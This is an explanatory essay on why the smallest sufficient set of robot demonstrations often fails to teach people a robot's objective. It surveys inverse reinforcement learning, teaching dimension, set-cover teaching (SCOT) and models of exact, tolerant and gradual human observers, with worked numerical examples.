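# Why the smallest sufficient set of robot examples often fails to teach people the robot's objective

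## How people learn a robot's objective from examples

Many robots use planning software to find the behavior that scores highest on a function called the reward function, or objective, which engineers write by hand or fit to data. People who ride in such a robot, work beside it or have to certify it want to know what it will do next. Since the objective determines what the robot does, it makes sense to teach it to them, and one way is to show them the robot acting in a few well-chosen situations. Researchers in human-robot interaction have considered choosing the smallest set of situations from which a perfect reasoner could rule out every wrong objective. This choice is appealing, but people often fail to learn the objective from such a set, both because of what an example can reveal and because people don't reason perfectly.

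Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, introduce the problem with a self-driving car that has to move into the right-hand lane. If the lane is empty, a cautious car and an aggressive one merge in much the same way, so a passenger learns nothing about how the car trades safety against speed. If another car is in the lane, the aggressive car speeds up and cuts in ahead, while the cautious car brakes and merges behind. A passenger who sees either maneuver learns something about the car's driving that also applies on other roads. Most of the highway situations they simulated were uninformative, like the empty lane. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work, guesses that a passenger who just rides along might need hours or even days to get a feel for how a car drives.

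### Objectives, features and weights

An environment is everything about a situation that the robot does not choose. For the car, it includes the lanes, the movements of other cars, and the car's own starting position and speed. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions by which the robot passes through an environment. A feature is a measurable property of behavior that the objective counts, such as closeness to other cars or the amount of turning. Each feature has a weight, a number that fixes how much the feature counts and whether it counts for or against. The objective R multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

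R = θ · φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

Here φ is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. The formula scores a single moment. To score a whole trajectory ξ, the robot adds up each feature over time, often counting later moments less, and multiplies the totals by the weights, which gives θ · φ(ξ). It then follows the trajectory with the highest score. A teaching example is this best trajectory in one environment.

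Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same weighted sum for highway driving, where a driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the curb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Huang and colleagues argue that this simple form loses no generality, because designers can make the features as complicated as they like. Their argument holds for the robot, but complicated features are harder for a person watching it to recognize.

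*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every step and 3 points for going through mud. With these weights, the robot takes a detour of two extra steps to avoid the mud, because 2 is less than 3, but goes straight through when the detour would take four. Someone who sees only the detour can conclude that mud costs at least as much as two steps. Someone who also sees the robot go through the mud can conclude that it costs no more than four. The two trajectories do not show that the cost is exactly three, but a viewer who estimates it at two and a half would still predict both choices correctly.

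The weights also cannot be determined completely from any number of examples. Doubling the penalties to 2 points per step and 6 for mud would not change the robot's behavior, so only the ratios between weights matter. Lee and colleagues therefore fix the length of the weight vector at one. This also rules out the objective in which every weight is zero, which would make all trajectories equally good and so be consistent with any behavior. *Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022), a survey, makes the broader claim that rescaling the reward and adding a constant to it does not change what the agent does. However, adding a constant is harmless only where all trajectories last equally long. One extra point per step would cancel the delivery robot's step penalty, so it would no longer lose points for detours.

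### The robot as teacher and the person as learner

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gives the standard definition of inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, deriving behavior from a reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the inverse problem ill-posed, because many settings of the reward function's weights can produce the same behavior.

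In most of this work the machine is the learner. Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine to learn driving from an expert because, although they could drive competently, they did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They added that people teach young adults to drive by demonstrating because it is easier than stating a reward function.

The same mathematics can also describe a human learner. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, applies the same form of inference to a robot that watches people to estimate what they want and to people who watch the robot to estimate what it is optimizing. When a person is the learner, the robot can choose what to show. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes the teacher's task as an optimization problem, which is to find the best set of demonstrations for a student who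 runs inverse reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues make the robot the teacher and a person the student.

There is decent evidence that people reason from behavior to purpose. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) reports that observers who watched robots at different stages of learning a task attributed goals to them, including goals about how to carry the task out, such as pushing a box quickly. A few observers concluded that the robot had no goal. Dragan reports that people identified a robot arm's target faster when the arm exaggerated its motion toward it. But these are mostly inferences about goals, and an objective also includes the weights that set trade-offs, which can all differ between two cars with the same destination. Huang notes that Bayesian models from cognitive science predicted human reasoning well in tasks about goals, which does not guarantee that they describe how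 people infer trade-offs.

### Beliefs over candidate objectives

Those models, and most of the work on teaching objectives, represent what a person thinks as a belief over candidate objectives. Each candidate is one setting of the weights that the observer considers possible. The observer starts with a prior belief P(θ) in each candidate, and after watching examples ξ₁ to ξₙ revises it by Bayes' rule:

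P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) = P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ) ÷ Z

P(ξ | θ) is the likelihood, the probability the observer would give to the trajectory ξ if the robot's weights were θ. Z is the sum of the numerator over all candidate weights and makes the revised beliefs add up to one. The likelihoods multiply because anyone who knew the weights would need no other example to work out what the robot does in a given environment. Continuous weights allow infinitely many candidates, so Huang approximates Z from a random sample of them.

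All the psychology sits in the likelihood. The simplest choice describes an ideal learner, the exact observer, who follows an all-or-nothing rule:

P(ξ | θ) = 1 if θ · φ(ξ) ≥ θ · φ(ξ′) for every trajectory ξ′ possible in that environment

P(ξ | θ) = 0 otherwise

The exact observer keeps a candidate objective if no other trajectory would have scored higher under it than the robot's, and otherwise discards it for good. If all candidates were equally credible at the start, the survivors remain equally credible. The order of the examples makes no difference.

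A grid world from Huang's thesis is small enough to work through by hand. A robot moves between squares and can end its trip on a dark blue or a light blue one. One of these is worth 10 points and the other 1, and grey squares cost either 10 points or nothing. That makes four candidate objectives, each with a prior belief of one quarter. In truth the dark blue square is worth 10 and grey squares cost 10. Suppose the robot starts right next to the dark blue square and steps onto it. It would have done the same if grey squares cost nothing, so belief in the truth cannot rise above one half, however carefully the observer thinks. Now suppose it starts beside the light blue square, ignores it, and travels all the way around the grey squares to the dark blue one. A robot that preferred light blue would have stopped at once, and a robot indifferent to grey would have cut across. One candidate survives.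 (Huang scores the candidates in this example with a graded likelihood, but the informative and the uninformative start are the same.)

So a single trajectory in the right environment can be enough for an observer who makes exact inferences to identify the robot's objective. Algorithms that look for the fewest sufficient examples depend on this.

### What the exact rule requires of a person

To apply the rule, a person has to see the trajectory exactly. This is easy in the grid world because the robot is always on one square or another. On a highway, the best trajectories for two sets of weights may differ only by a slightly earlier turn of the wheel or a meter of following distance. Huang and colleagues point out that a machine learner can receive the robot's states as data, but people have no direct access to them. They add that people may not be able to tell a perfectly optimal trajectory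 from one that is very slightly worse. The exact observer distinguishes these two as sharply as it distinguishes merging ahead from merging behind.

A person would also have to know the alternatives, because the rule compares what the robot did with everything it could have done. A viewer who never thinks of the detour learns nothing about mud from a robot that drives straight through it. Lee and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to go through a trajectory step by step and consider every other action, and that they naturally think of a few alternatives. The alternatives they think of depend on what they already believe. Someone who has just watched the delivery robot avoid mud expects it to avoid mud again, and compares what it does next with that expectation.

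An observer who knows the alternatives must also work out which of them is best under each candidate objective. This is hard even for computers. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) list the disproportionate growth of solution complexity with problem size among the field's central difficulties. A passenger does not make all these comparisons in the seconds that a merge takes. At most, a passenger might ask whether a cautious driver would have done the same, which compares two or three rough types of driver and leaves out the other candidate objectives.

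The person must also remember what every example ruled out. After the fifth example, the exact observer still excludes every objective that the first one eliminated. Lee and colleagues thought this unrealistic enough that they let participants in their study rewatch the robot's demonstrations as often as they liked before the test.

Two more assumptions are easy to overlook because the rule doesn't state them. The observer has to believe that the robot acts optimally, and has to judge it by the same features that the robot's objective counts. A person might come close to meeting all these requirements in a grid world with four candidates, but in traffic I expect most people would fail to meet several at once. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the exact rule as a starting point and compare it with more cautious forms of updating, which keep a candidate if the robot's trajectory is near-optimal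 under it.

### Prediction as the measure of success

Researchers in this area do not test whether someone has learned an objective by asking for the weights. Huang and colleagues hold that people can understand an objective without being able to write down the equation or even assign the right reward to a given behavior. A passenger needs a qualitative sense of the trade-offs. Abbeel and Ng could not state the weights behind their own driving. If experienced drivers cannot give their own weights, asking them for a car's weights can hardly show whether they understand the car.

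Even a person who had memorized the correct weights, such as "mud 3, step 1", would still have to plan the robot's route to know where it will go. Lee and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to derive the best behavior from a numerical reward function, especially when there are many features or when a feature is hard to define, such as aggressiveness in driving. They cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues which suggests that people understand a robot's behavior better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. Conversely, Abbeel and Ng proved that their learning algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it might never recover that function.

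The usual test is therefore whether people can predict what the robot will do in situations they have not seen. Huang and colleagues asked participants to pick out the car's trajectory from several in new driving environments. They considered having people drive as they thought the car would, but dropped the idea because people find it harder to drive like someone else than like themselves. Lee and colleagues asked participants to work out the robot's best path in six new environments for each of three tasks.

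Such scores depend heavily on the choice of test. Everyone can predict a car on an empty road, so a test made of empty roads would make any teaching method look excellent. Lee and colleagues rated a test as easier when more of the objectives a learner might plausibly still believe would lead to the right answer. Their participants found the best path in 86 percent of the easy tests and only 40 percent of the hard ones. A correct prediction also doesn't show how the person arrived at it. Huang suggests that people may compare a new scene with the most similar one they remember and expect the same maneuver, with little or no inference about weights. People who do this might predict well in familiar-looking traffic and badly elsewhere, so the test situations have to differ enough from the examples that memory alone would fail.

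## How the smallest sufficient set of examples is computed

Computer scientists were looking for the smallest sufficient set of examples long before anyone used such sets to teach people a robot's objective. They began with yes-or-no classification, in which an example is an item with its correct label. The methods for robot objectives take their definition of success and their main algorithm from this work.

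### Teaching dimension

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) describes a teacher who knows a rule and a learner who knows only a list of possible rules. The teacher shows labeled items until just one rule on the list agrees with all the labels. Some rules take more items to teach than others, even when the teacher chooses the best items. The teaching dimension of the list is the number of items needed to teach its hardest rule.

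Suppose a point on a grid counts as a "yes" if it lies inside a hidden rectangle. Six points are enough to teach any such rectangle. The teacher shows two opposite corners, labeled "yes", and for each corner the two neighboring points just outside the rectangle, labeled "no". The corners ensure that the learner's rectangle is at least as large as the true one, and the outside points ensure that it is no larger. Points deep inside the rectangle or far away from it would give the learner no further information.

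Other lists of candidate rules require many more examples. Suppose the correct rule labels every item "yes", and each wrong rule labels just one item "no", with a different item for each wrong rule. Each example then eliminates only one wrong rule, so the teacher needs as many examples as there are wrong rules. This is the worst case, because a teacher never needs more than one example to eliminate a wrong rule.

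Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for every learner whose rule agrees with the labels. Otherwise the teacher and the learner could agree on a code in which, for example, showing the third item first stands for the fifth rule. The definition therefore assumes little about the learner beyond that it drops every rule that contradicts a label, which the exact observer of a robot does by definition.

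Goldman and Kearns also proved that finding the smallest set of examples is equivalent to a standard problem called minimum set cover. Given a collection of objects and many overlapping sets of them, the problem is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every object. In teaching, the objects are the wrong rules, and each example corresponds to the set of wrong rules it eliminates. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The usual shortcut is greedy selection, in which the teacher takes the example that eliminates the most wrong rules, then the one that eliminates the most of those left, until none remain.

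### A minimal set with one example

The delivery robot that avoids mud shows how this applies to objectives. Suppose a viewer knows that each step carries a penalty of 1 and each mud square an additional penalty of m, where m is 1, 3 or 5. The true value of m is 3. The robot can take three routes to its destination. Route A is the shortest but crosses two mud squares. Route B crosses one mud square and takes two extra steps, and route C crosses none and takes six extra steps. The steps that all three routes share don't affect the choice, so the penalties to compare are 2m for A, m + 2 for B and 6 for C.

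| Cost of mud | Route A (2m) | Route B (m + 2) | Route C (6) | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | A |
| m = 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | B |
| m = 5 | 10 | 7 | 6 | C |

Each candidate objective makes a different route best. The robot takes B, and an exact observer concludes from two comparisons that m is 3. B is at least as good as A only if m is at least 2, which eliminates 1. B is at least as good as C only if m is at most 4, which eliminates 5.

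The teacher could also show the robot's two trips from the previous section. The two-step detour around the mud eliminates only m = 1, and the trip straight through it eliminates only m = 5. Greedy selection therefore picks route B first, because it eliminates both, and then stops with a minimal set of one example. Adding the other two trips would only eliminate the same candidates again, which greedy selection counts as no gain, so the teaching depends on the viewer reading route B correctly.

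### From choices to inequalities

A teacher can check three candidates one by one. When the weights vary continuously, there are infinitely many candidates, so the teacher needs another way to track which ones an example eliminates. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) turn every choice the robot makes into inequalities the weights must satisfy.

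Suppose the robot is in state s and takes action a. Let μ(s, a) be the list of feature totals for the rest of the trip if the robot starts with a and then continues with its usual best behavior. If it started with some other action b instead, the totals would be μ(s, b). Since the robot chose a, its weights θ must make a at least as good as b:

θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every other action b

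The two bounds on m in the mud example are inequalities of this kind. With two weights, each possible objective is a point in a plane, and each inequality rules out the points on one side of a straight line through the origin. After several choices, the remaining points form a wedge with its tip at the origin, or a many-sided cone if there are more than two weights. This region contains every objective under which all the choices shown so far were optimal.

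Cakmak and Lopes measure the learner's uncertainty by the volume of this region. Their algorithm draws many random weight vectors from a box of plausible values. For each possible starting square, it computes the robot's best trajectory and counts how many of the vectors would remain possible if the learner saw that trajectory. It selects the trajectory that leaves the fewest possible vectors, and repeats the search until the share of vectors that remain possible falls below a threshold.

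The algorithm was tested on two small maps. On the first, the robot heads for a star across light and dark gray squares. When both kinds of square carried the same penalty, the algorithm chose one demonstration, starting at the farthest point from the star, where the two ways around are equally long. When dark squares carried a larger penalty, it again chose one demonstration but moved the start to a place where the short dark route and the long light route have almost the same total penalty. On the second map, the robot can end its trip at either a star or a diamond. One demonstration was not enough, because a robot that goes to the star might be attracted to the star or might be avoiding the diamond.

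The chosen starting squares resemble the points at the edge of the hidden rectangle. At these squares, a small change in the weights would change what the robot does, so an exact observer learns the most from them. I suspect they are also among the hardest examples for a person to judge, because the route the robot rejects looks nearly as good as the one it takes.

The learner in these tests was a program running a form of inverse reinforcement learning. On average, it needed about 16 times as many demonstrations from random starting squares to do equally well on the first map, and about 8 times as many on the second. Eighty people also took part, as teachers who chose demonstrations for a simulated robot. Of the 40 who received no guidance, 5 chose an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 whom Cakmak and Lopes told to look for places with several viable routes. These results measure how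 well people select examples, but not what people would learn from a minimal set.

### The set-cover algorithm

Volume is an awkward measure of what a learner still has to find out. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone has to tune the volume threshold for every map. If it is too low, the algorithm never stops, and if it is too high, it stops before the learner knows enough to behave well. Sampling also becomes unreliable when there are many weights, because the remaining region can be so small that hardly any random vectors fall inside it.

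Ties cause a further problem. Suppose the robot turns left at a junction in one demonstration and right at the same junction in another, because both ways are equally good. The inequalities then force the two ways to have equal value. The weights for which this holds form a flat surface, which has no volume, so the algorithm calculates that no uncertainty remains, even though the surface contains infinitely many different objectives.

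Brown and Niekum therefore count inequalities instead of measuring volume. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps:

1. Compute the robot's best behavior everywhere on the map, and the feature totals μ(s, a) for every action in every state.
2. Write down the inequalities for all of the robot's optimal actions. The weights that satisfy all of them form the behavioral equivalence class, which is the set of objectives under which this behavior is optimal.
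3. Remove each inequality that the others already imply. The test is to leave it out and search for weights that satisfy the others but violate it, which linear programming does quickly. If no such weights exist, the inequality is unnecessary.
4. Generate the robot's best trajectory from each possible start, and note which of the remaining inequalities it reveals.
5. Select the trajectory that reveals the most inequalities, then the one that reveals the most of those still missing, until none are missing.

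A map of six squares in two rows illustrates the first three steps. The exit is at the top left, and a gray square lies between it and the top right corner. Starting from that corner, the robot avoids the gray square by taking the bottom row. The inequalities for all the squares reduce to two: white squares earn no points, and the gray square loses at least 2.539 times as many points as a white one. (The number isn't round because later steps count slightly less than earlier ones.) A trip from the top right corner reveals both inequalities, so it is a sufficient set by itself. A less informative trip shows only that gray is no better than white, so a learner who sees it might still think that both lose the same number of points.

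The methods were compared on 20 random maps of 81 squares, with eight features. Each example was a single choice in one square. A program estimated the objective from the examples and planned with that estimate. The measure of error was the number of squares in which the program's action was wrong.

| How the examples were chosen | Average number of examples | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
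| Volume method, ten million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | none |

The volume method found smaller sets, but they were insufficient. The comparison is a little unfair to this method, because Brown and Niekum did not tune its threshold and stopped it when no new example reduced the estimated volume. Still, its sets grew as they gave it more samples, which suggests that poor volume estimates caused much of the problem. Random sets of about the same size as SCOT's led to about fifteen times as many wrong actions, so the choice of examples clearly matters for this learner.

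Without step 3, the algorithm selected almost four times as many examples (roughly fifty more), and the learner did not do meaningfully better. Brown and Niekum attribute the small difference in error to randomness in the learner. But this learner is a program, run with a setting that assigns almost no probability to a clearly suboptimal demonstration. That makes it close to an exact observer, so its results don't show that a person would gain nothing from the longer set.

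In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) found the same structure for learners that copy the teacher's actions without inferring an objective. In their main example, a board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to pick the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. Two of the 15,624 possible boards are enough to teach the rule. One has the best diamond in the first slot and a diamond with one edge fewer in the last. The other has a tie between two or more of the best diamonds.

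The set is this small because the learner scores each slot by only two features, its position and the number of edges. With two weights, the region consistent with the examples is a wedge with two sides, so at most two inequalities matter. With three or more weights, the region can have any number of sides. Two boards are also enough only if the learner starts with exactly the right features. Someone unsure whether the colors of the diamonds or the empty slots matter could not tell from two boards.

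Bharti and colleagues use strict inequalities, which avoids a small flaw in the other definitions. Brown and Niekum claim that any weights in the behavioral equivalence class lead to behavior as good as the robot's, as long as some states are worth more than others. This claim fails for weights on the boundary of the class. If a learner believes that the penalty for gray is exactly 2.539 times the penalty for white, both routes on the six-square map look equally good, and the learner may cross the gray square even though that route is worse under the true objective.

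### How close greedy selection comes to the minimum

Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so Bharti and colleagues offer greedy selection, which SCOT also uses, as a practical alternative. Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation (about 0.63) to the minimum number of demonstrations. This can't be literally true, since no sufficient set can be 63 percent of the size of the smallest one.

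In a related problem, the teacher may show only a fixed number of examples and wants to eliminate as much as possible. Greedy selection then achieves at least 63 percent of what the best choice of the same number would achieve. Cakmak and Lopes give a bound of this type for how much uncertainty the demonstrations remove. The classical result is weaker for the number of examples needed to eliminate everything. Goldman and Kearns cite Chvátal's proof that a greedy cover exceeds the smallest one by at most a logarithmic factor, so the possible excess grows slowly with the size of the problem. Bharti and colleagues derive a factor of this kind for their learner, the logarithm of the number of available actions minus one.

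A small example shows the difference between the two guarantees. Suppose there are six wrong objectives, numbered 1 to 6, and three examples to choose from. P eliminates 1, 2 and 3, Q eliminates 4, 5 and 6, and R eliminates 1, 2, 4 and 5. P and Q together are sufficient. Greedy selection starts with R, because it eliminates the most objectives, and then has to add both P and Q to eliminate 3 and 6. After two examples it has eliminated five of the six objectives, well over 63 percent of what P and Q would have eliminated. But it needs three examples to eliminate all six, and R is redundant once P and Q are both included.

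The sets researchers call minimal are often built greedily and may include a few more examples than the true minimum. I don't think this matters much in practice, because an exact observer still gets the right answer from any of these sets. The assumption about the learner matters more. Brown and Niekum prove their result for Bayesian and maximum-likelihood learners on the condition that demonstrations contain no errors, which they treat as the limit where the learner gives zero probability to any suboptimal action. In that limit, the learner no longer makes graded judgments and follows the same all-or-nothing rule as the exact observer.

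### When one map is not enough

The guarantee also covers only the map the algorithm used to compute the set. A learner who can reproduce the robot's behavior everywhere on that map might predict it badly on another, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to predict what the robot will do in new situations.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that more examples from the same map may not help. Suppose every possible delivery in a building crosses exactly one mud square. Mud then adds the same penalty to every route, so it cancels out of all comparisons between them. A viewer could learn how the robot ranks every pair of routes in this building without finding out whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 5. One delivery in a building with a dry detour might be enough to tell which it is.

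Their theorem generalizes this. Each map has a set of differences in feature totals, one for each pair of possible trajectories. If a second map has a difference that no combination of the first map's differences can produce, then some wrong objective agrees with all possible feedback on the first map but conflicts with feedback on the second. To prove this, they find a direction in which changing the weights affects no comparison on the first map. In the building above, this means changing only the weight on mud. They then move the true weights far enough in that direction to reverse a preference on the second map.

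Under the theorem, a single map can still be sufficient. Larian and colleagues also compare two grid worlds with the same objective but different layouts, one of which constrains the weights more tightly. The tighter layout teaches everything the looser one could, so a teacher who happened to choose it would not need the other. They report the same dependence on layout across 200 randomly sampled layouts.

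They extend set cover with an algorithm that first selects maps greedily until these provide every inequality available from the training maps, and then selects feedback within those maps. They tested it in two simulated domains, generating 50 maps for each and keeping ten aside for testing. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 maps in one domain and 5.5 in the other, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random selection of feedback under the same budget. The objectives learned from the algorithm's examples led to optimal behavior on all the test maps in the first domain and came close in the second, while random selection did worse in both. However, random selection was the only comparison, and the learner was again a program.

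In the same work, five demonstrations left less ambiguity about the weights than five direct comparisons, each between two trajectories. A demonstration yields an inequality for every alternative the robot passed up, while a comparison yields only one, which is why a few demonstrations can narrow down the weights so much.

### What minimal sets are good for

Minimizing the number of examples makes sense for machine learners, because a program that draws every valid conclusion from each example learns just as much from a smaller sufficient set, in less time. The benefit is greater when demonstrations are expensive or dangerous, and Brown and Niekum note that their method can be extended to demonstrations with different costs. Cakmak and Lopes also had in mind training for pilots and surgeons, which requires a lot of practice time.

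In teaching theory, the size of the smallest sufficient set also measures how hard a task is to teach, independently of any particular learner. It is also the fewest questions a learner could need to identify the right rule by asking its own. Goldman and Kearns point out that any series of questions and answers that identifies the rule would have been a sufficient set for a teacher, so it cannot be shorter than the minimum.

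Brown and Niekum used SCOT in this way on 100 random maps to judge four ways of choosing questions. The best one, which asks about the state where a mistake might lose the most reward, did almost as well as the set-cover examples. A popular strategy that asks where the learner is most unsure about the action ended up no better than random questions. A greedy set may be larger than the minimum, so SCOT estimates the limit but doesn't prove it.

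They also found that a program learns faster from such examples if it knows that a teacher selected them. It can then also learn from what the teacher left out, because a teacher with a different objective would have chosen different examples. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, such a program needed fewer examples than a standard Bayesian learner.

Brown and Niekum suggest that showing people a few maximally informative examples "can be a simple yet powerful way to convey intention." But all of their learners were programs, and researchers did not test set-cover examples on people until later grid-world experiments.

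## What happens when one example is missed or misread

Any sufficient set teaches the objective to an exact observer who sees every example correctly. A minimal set has no spare examples to help an observer who doesn't. Suppose the other examples in the set already rule out every wrong candidate that a given example rules out. The teacher could then leave that example out and still have a sufficient set, so the set was not minimal. Each example in a minimal set must therefore be the only one that rules out some wrong candidate, and an observer who misses it is left with both that candidate and the true objective.

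The extra examples in a greedy set may not help when an observer misses an example. In the earlier case with six wrong objectives, an observer who missed R could still rule out all six, but one who missed P or Q could not.

The proof does not show how much a missed example matters. The surviving candidate may lead to nearly the same behavior as the true objective, in which case the observer's predictions will be almost as accurate. But the chance of missing something grows with the size of the set. SCOT's sets on the 81-square maps average about 17 examples, and an observer who overlooks one example in twenty would see all 17 only 42 percent of the time.

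### Missing a trip and misreading one

In the mud example, the smallest sufficient set is a single trip along route B, which shows that the penalty for mud is 3 points rather than 1 or 5. If the viewer looks away during the trip, all three values remain equally credible. The viewer hasn't formed a false belief, and seeing the trip again would teach them the penalty.

Misreading the trip does more damage than missing it. Suppose the viewer thinks the robot crossed two mud squares instead of one, and so mistakes route B for route A. Route A is best only if mud costs 1, so an exact observer becomes certain of the wrong value. Later examples can't correct this, because Bayes' rule can't raise a belief of zero. If the next trip fits a cost of 1, the observer stays certain of the wrong value. If it doesn't, no candidate remains, and the formula divides zero by zero. The observer could then tell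 that something had gone wrong, but couldn't use the rule to find out which example was the problem.

A mistake in reasoning can have the same effect as missing or misreading an example. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) studies learners who see each example correctly but sometimes err when they check whether a candidate rule fits it. It compares a naive learner, who discards every rule that seems to fail a check, with a prudent learner, who picks the rule that passes the most checks.

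The smallest case has two rules and two examples. The true rule fits both examples and the false rule fits neither. The learner misjudges whether a rule fits 10 percent of the time on the first example and 20 percent of the time on the second. Learning from one example requires judging both rules correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first example and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the second. Adding the second example to the first raises the prudent learner's chance to 0.89 but lowers the naive learner's to 0.71. The naive learner eliminates rules permanently, so each additional example is another chance to discard the true rule.

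Telle and colleagues also state a theorem that more examples can never hurt the prudent learner, as long as the error rate is below one half and the same for every rule. The theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose the learner has seen the first example above, and the teacher adds one that the learner misjudges 40 percent of the time. The chance that the true rule has the highest count then falls from 0.81 to 0.75, because the prudent learner gives an unreliable check as much weight as a reliable one. In this two-rule case, the theorem holds if all examples have the same error rate. If error rates differ, an example that is hard to judge can hurt even a learner who never eliminates a rule.

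### When a wrong objective fits almost as well

A viewer can also see route B correctly, reason correctly about it, and still learn nothing from it. Whether the penalty for mud is 1 or 5, route B is only one point worse than the best choice, and the viewer may not be able to tell that it isn't the best.

The size of this shortfall determines how strongly an example speaks against a candidate objective θ. If ξ is the trajectory the observer saw, and ξ_θ is the best trajectory under θ in the same environment, then

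gap(θ) = θ · φ(ξ_θ) − θ · φ(ξ)

The gap is zero if the robot's trajectory is optimal under θ, and otherwise positive. Huang and colleagues use it to define two kinds of approximate observer. The tolerant observer eliminates a candidate only if its gap is larger than some threshold τ:

P(ξ | θ) = 1 if gap(θ) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

With τ = 0, this is the exact observer again. The gradual observer never eliminates a candidate but believes in it less as the gap grows:

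P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−λ × gap(θ))

The number λ sets how sharply belief falls, and a very large λ makes the gradual observer almost exact. The same formula also covers the reverse case, where the learner reasons perfectly and the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues also consider other measures of the gap, such as the physical distance between the two trajectories, because people may confuse trajectories that look alike even when their scores differ.

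A tolerant observer with a threshold of 1 sees route B and keeps all three costs of mud. The teacher can do better with two other trips:

- In trip X, the robot takes a four-step detour around two mud squares. If mud cost 1, going straight through would have cost only 2 points, so the detour is 2 points worse than the best route.
- In trip Y, the robot crosses two mud squares to avoid an eight-step detour. If mud cost 5, crossing would cost 10 points, which is 2 points worse than the detour.

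Both trips are optimal if mud costs 3. X rules out a cost of 1 and Y rules out a cost of 5, each by more than the threshold. So the tolerant observer learns the objective from X and Y together but not from B, although an exact observer needs only B.

A longer example can sometimes make differences clear without adding more examples. If every part of the route B problem were doubled, A would have four mud squares, B would have two mud squares and four extra steps, and C would have twelve extra steps. The gaps would double to 2, and the tolerant observer would learn the objective from this one trip. This assumes that people's tolerance is a fixed number of points. If it is a percentage of the total, a longer trip is no easier to judge. An algorithm that only counts eliminated candidates scores both trips equally, because both eliminate the same two.

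The gradual observer learns something from every trip. With λ = 1 and equal belief in the three costs at the start, route B multiplies the belief in each wrong cost by exp(−1), or about 0.37. Belief in the truth becomes

1 ÷ (1 + 0.37 + 0.37) = 0.58

After the robot shows X and Y, each wrong cost has a factor of exp(−2), or about 0.14, and belief in the truth is 0.79. If the robot shows both twice, the factor is exp(−4), and belief in the truth reaches 0.96. These figures use unnormalized likelihoods, as Huang and colleagues do in their experiments. If the likelihoods of the possible routes are made to add up to one under each cost of mud, belief in the truth is slightly lower, at 0.52 after B and 0.77 after X and Y.

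Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, describe a learner simpler than the gradual observer, who has only one guess at a time. This learner keeps the guess until an example contradicts it, then switches to another at random, and is less likely to choose one that earlier examples strongly contradicted. They prove that the probability that the learner holds a particular guess equals the belief that a gradual observer of this type would have in it. A teacher who plans for gradual beliefs is therefore also planning for many people who each hold one opinion and occasionally change it, even if none of them keeps a list of beliefs and multiplies them by exponentials.

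### Clear differences and redundancy

Larger gaps help a viewer who sees every trip but can't judge fine differences, but they don't help a viewer who looks away. Suppose an exact observer misses each showing with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The observer then learns the objective from route B with probability 0.80. Learning it from X and Y requires seeing both, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the robot shows X and Y twice each, the observer sees each at least once with probability 0.96, so the probability of success rises to 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92.

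The table adds some other combinations. The tolerant and gradual observers in it see every trip.

| Trips shown | Exact observer who misses a fifth of the showings: chance of success | Tolerant observer (threshold 1): learns the objective? | Gradual observer (λ = 1): belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.80 | No | 0.58 |
| B twice | 0.96 | No | 0.79 |
| X and Y | 0.64 | Yes | 0.79 |
| B, X and Y | 0.93 | Yes | 0.91 |
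| X and Y, twice each | 0.92 | Yes | 0.96 |
| B four times | above 0.99 | No | 0.96 |

If inattention is the only problem, repeating B is the best use of the robot's time. Repeating B is also as good as X and Y for the gradual observer, because two small gaps count as much as one gap of twice the size. But a tolerant observer could watch route B a hundred times and still consider all three costs possible. The two remedies therefore address different problems, and the right mix depends on whether people resemble the tolerant or the gradual observer, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

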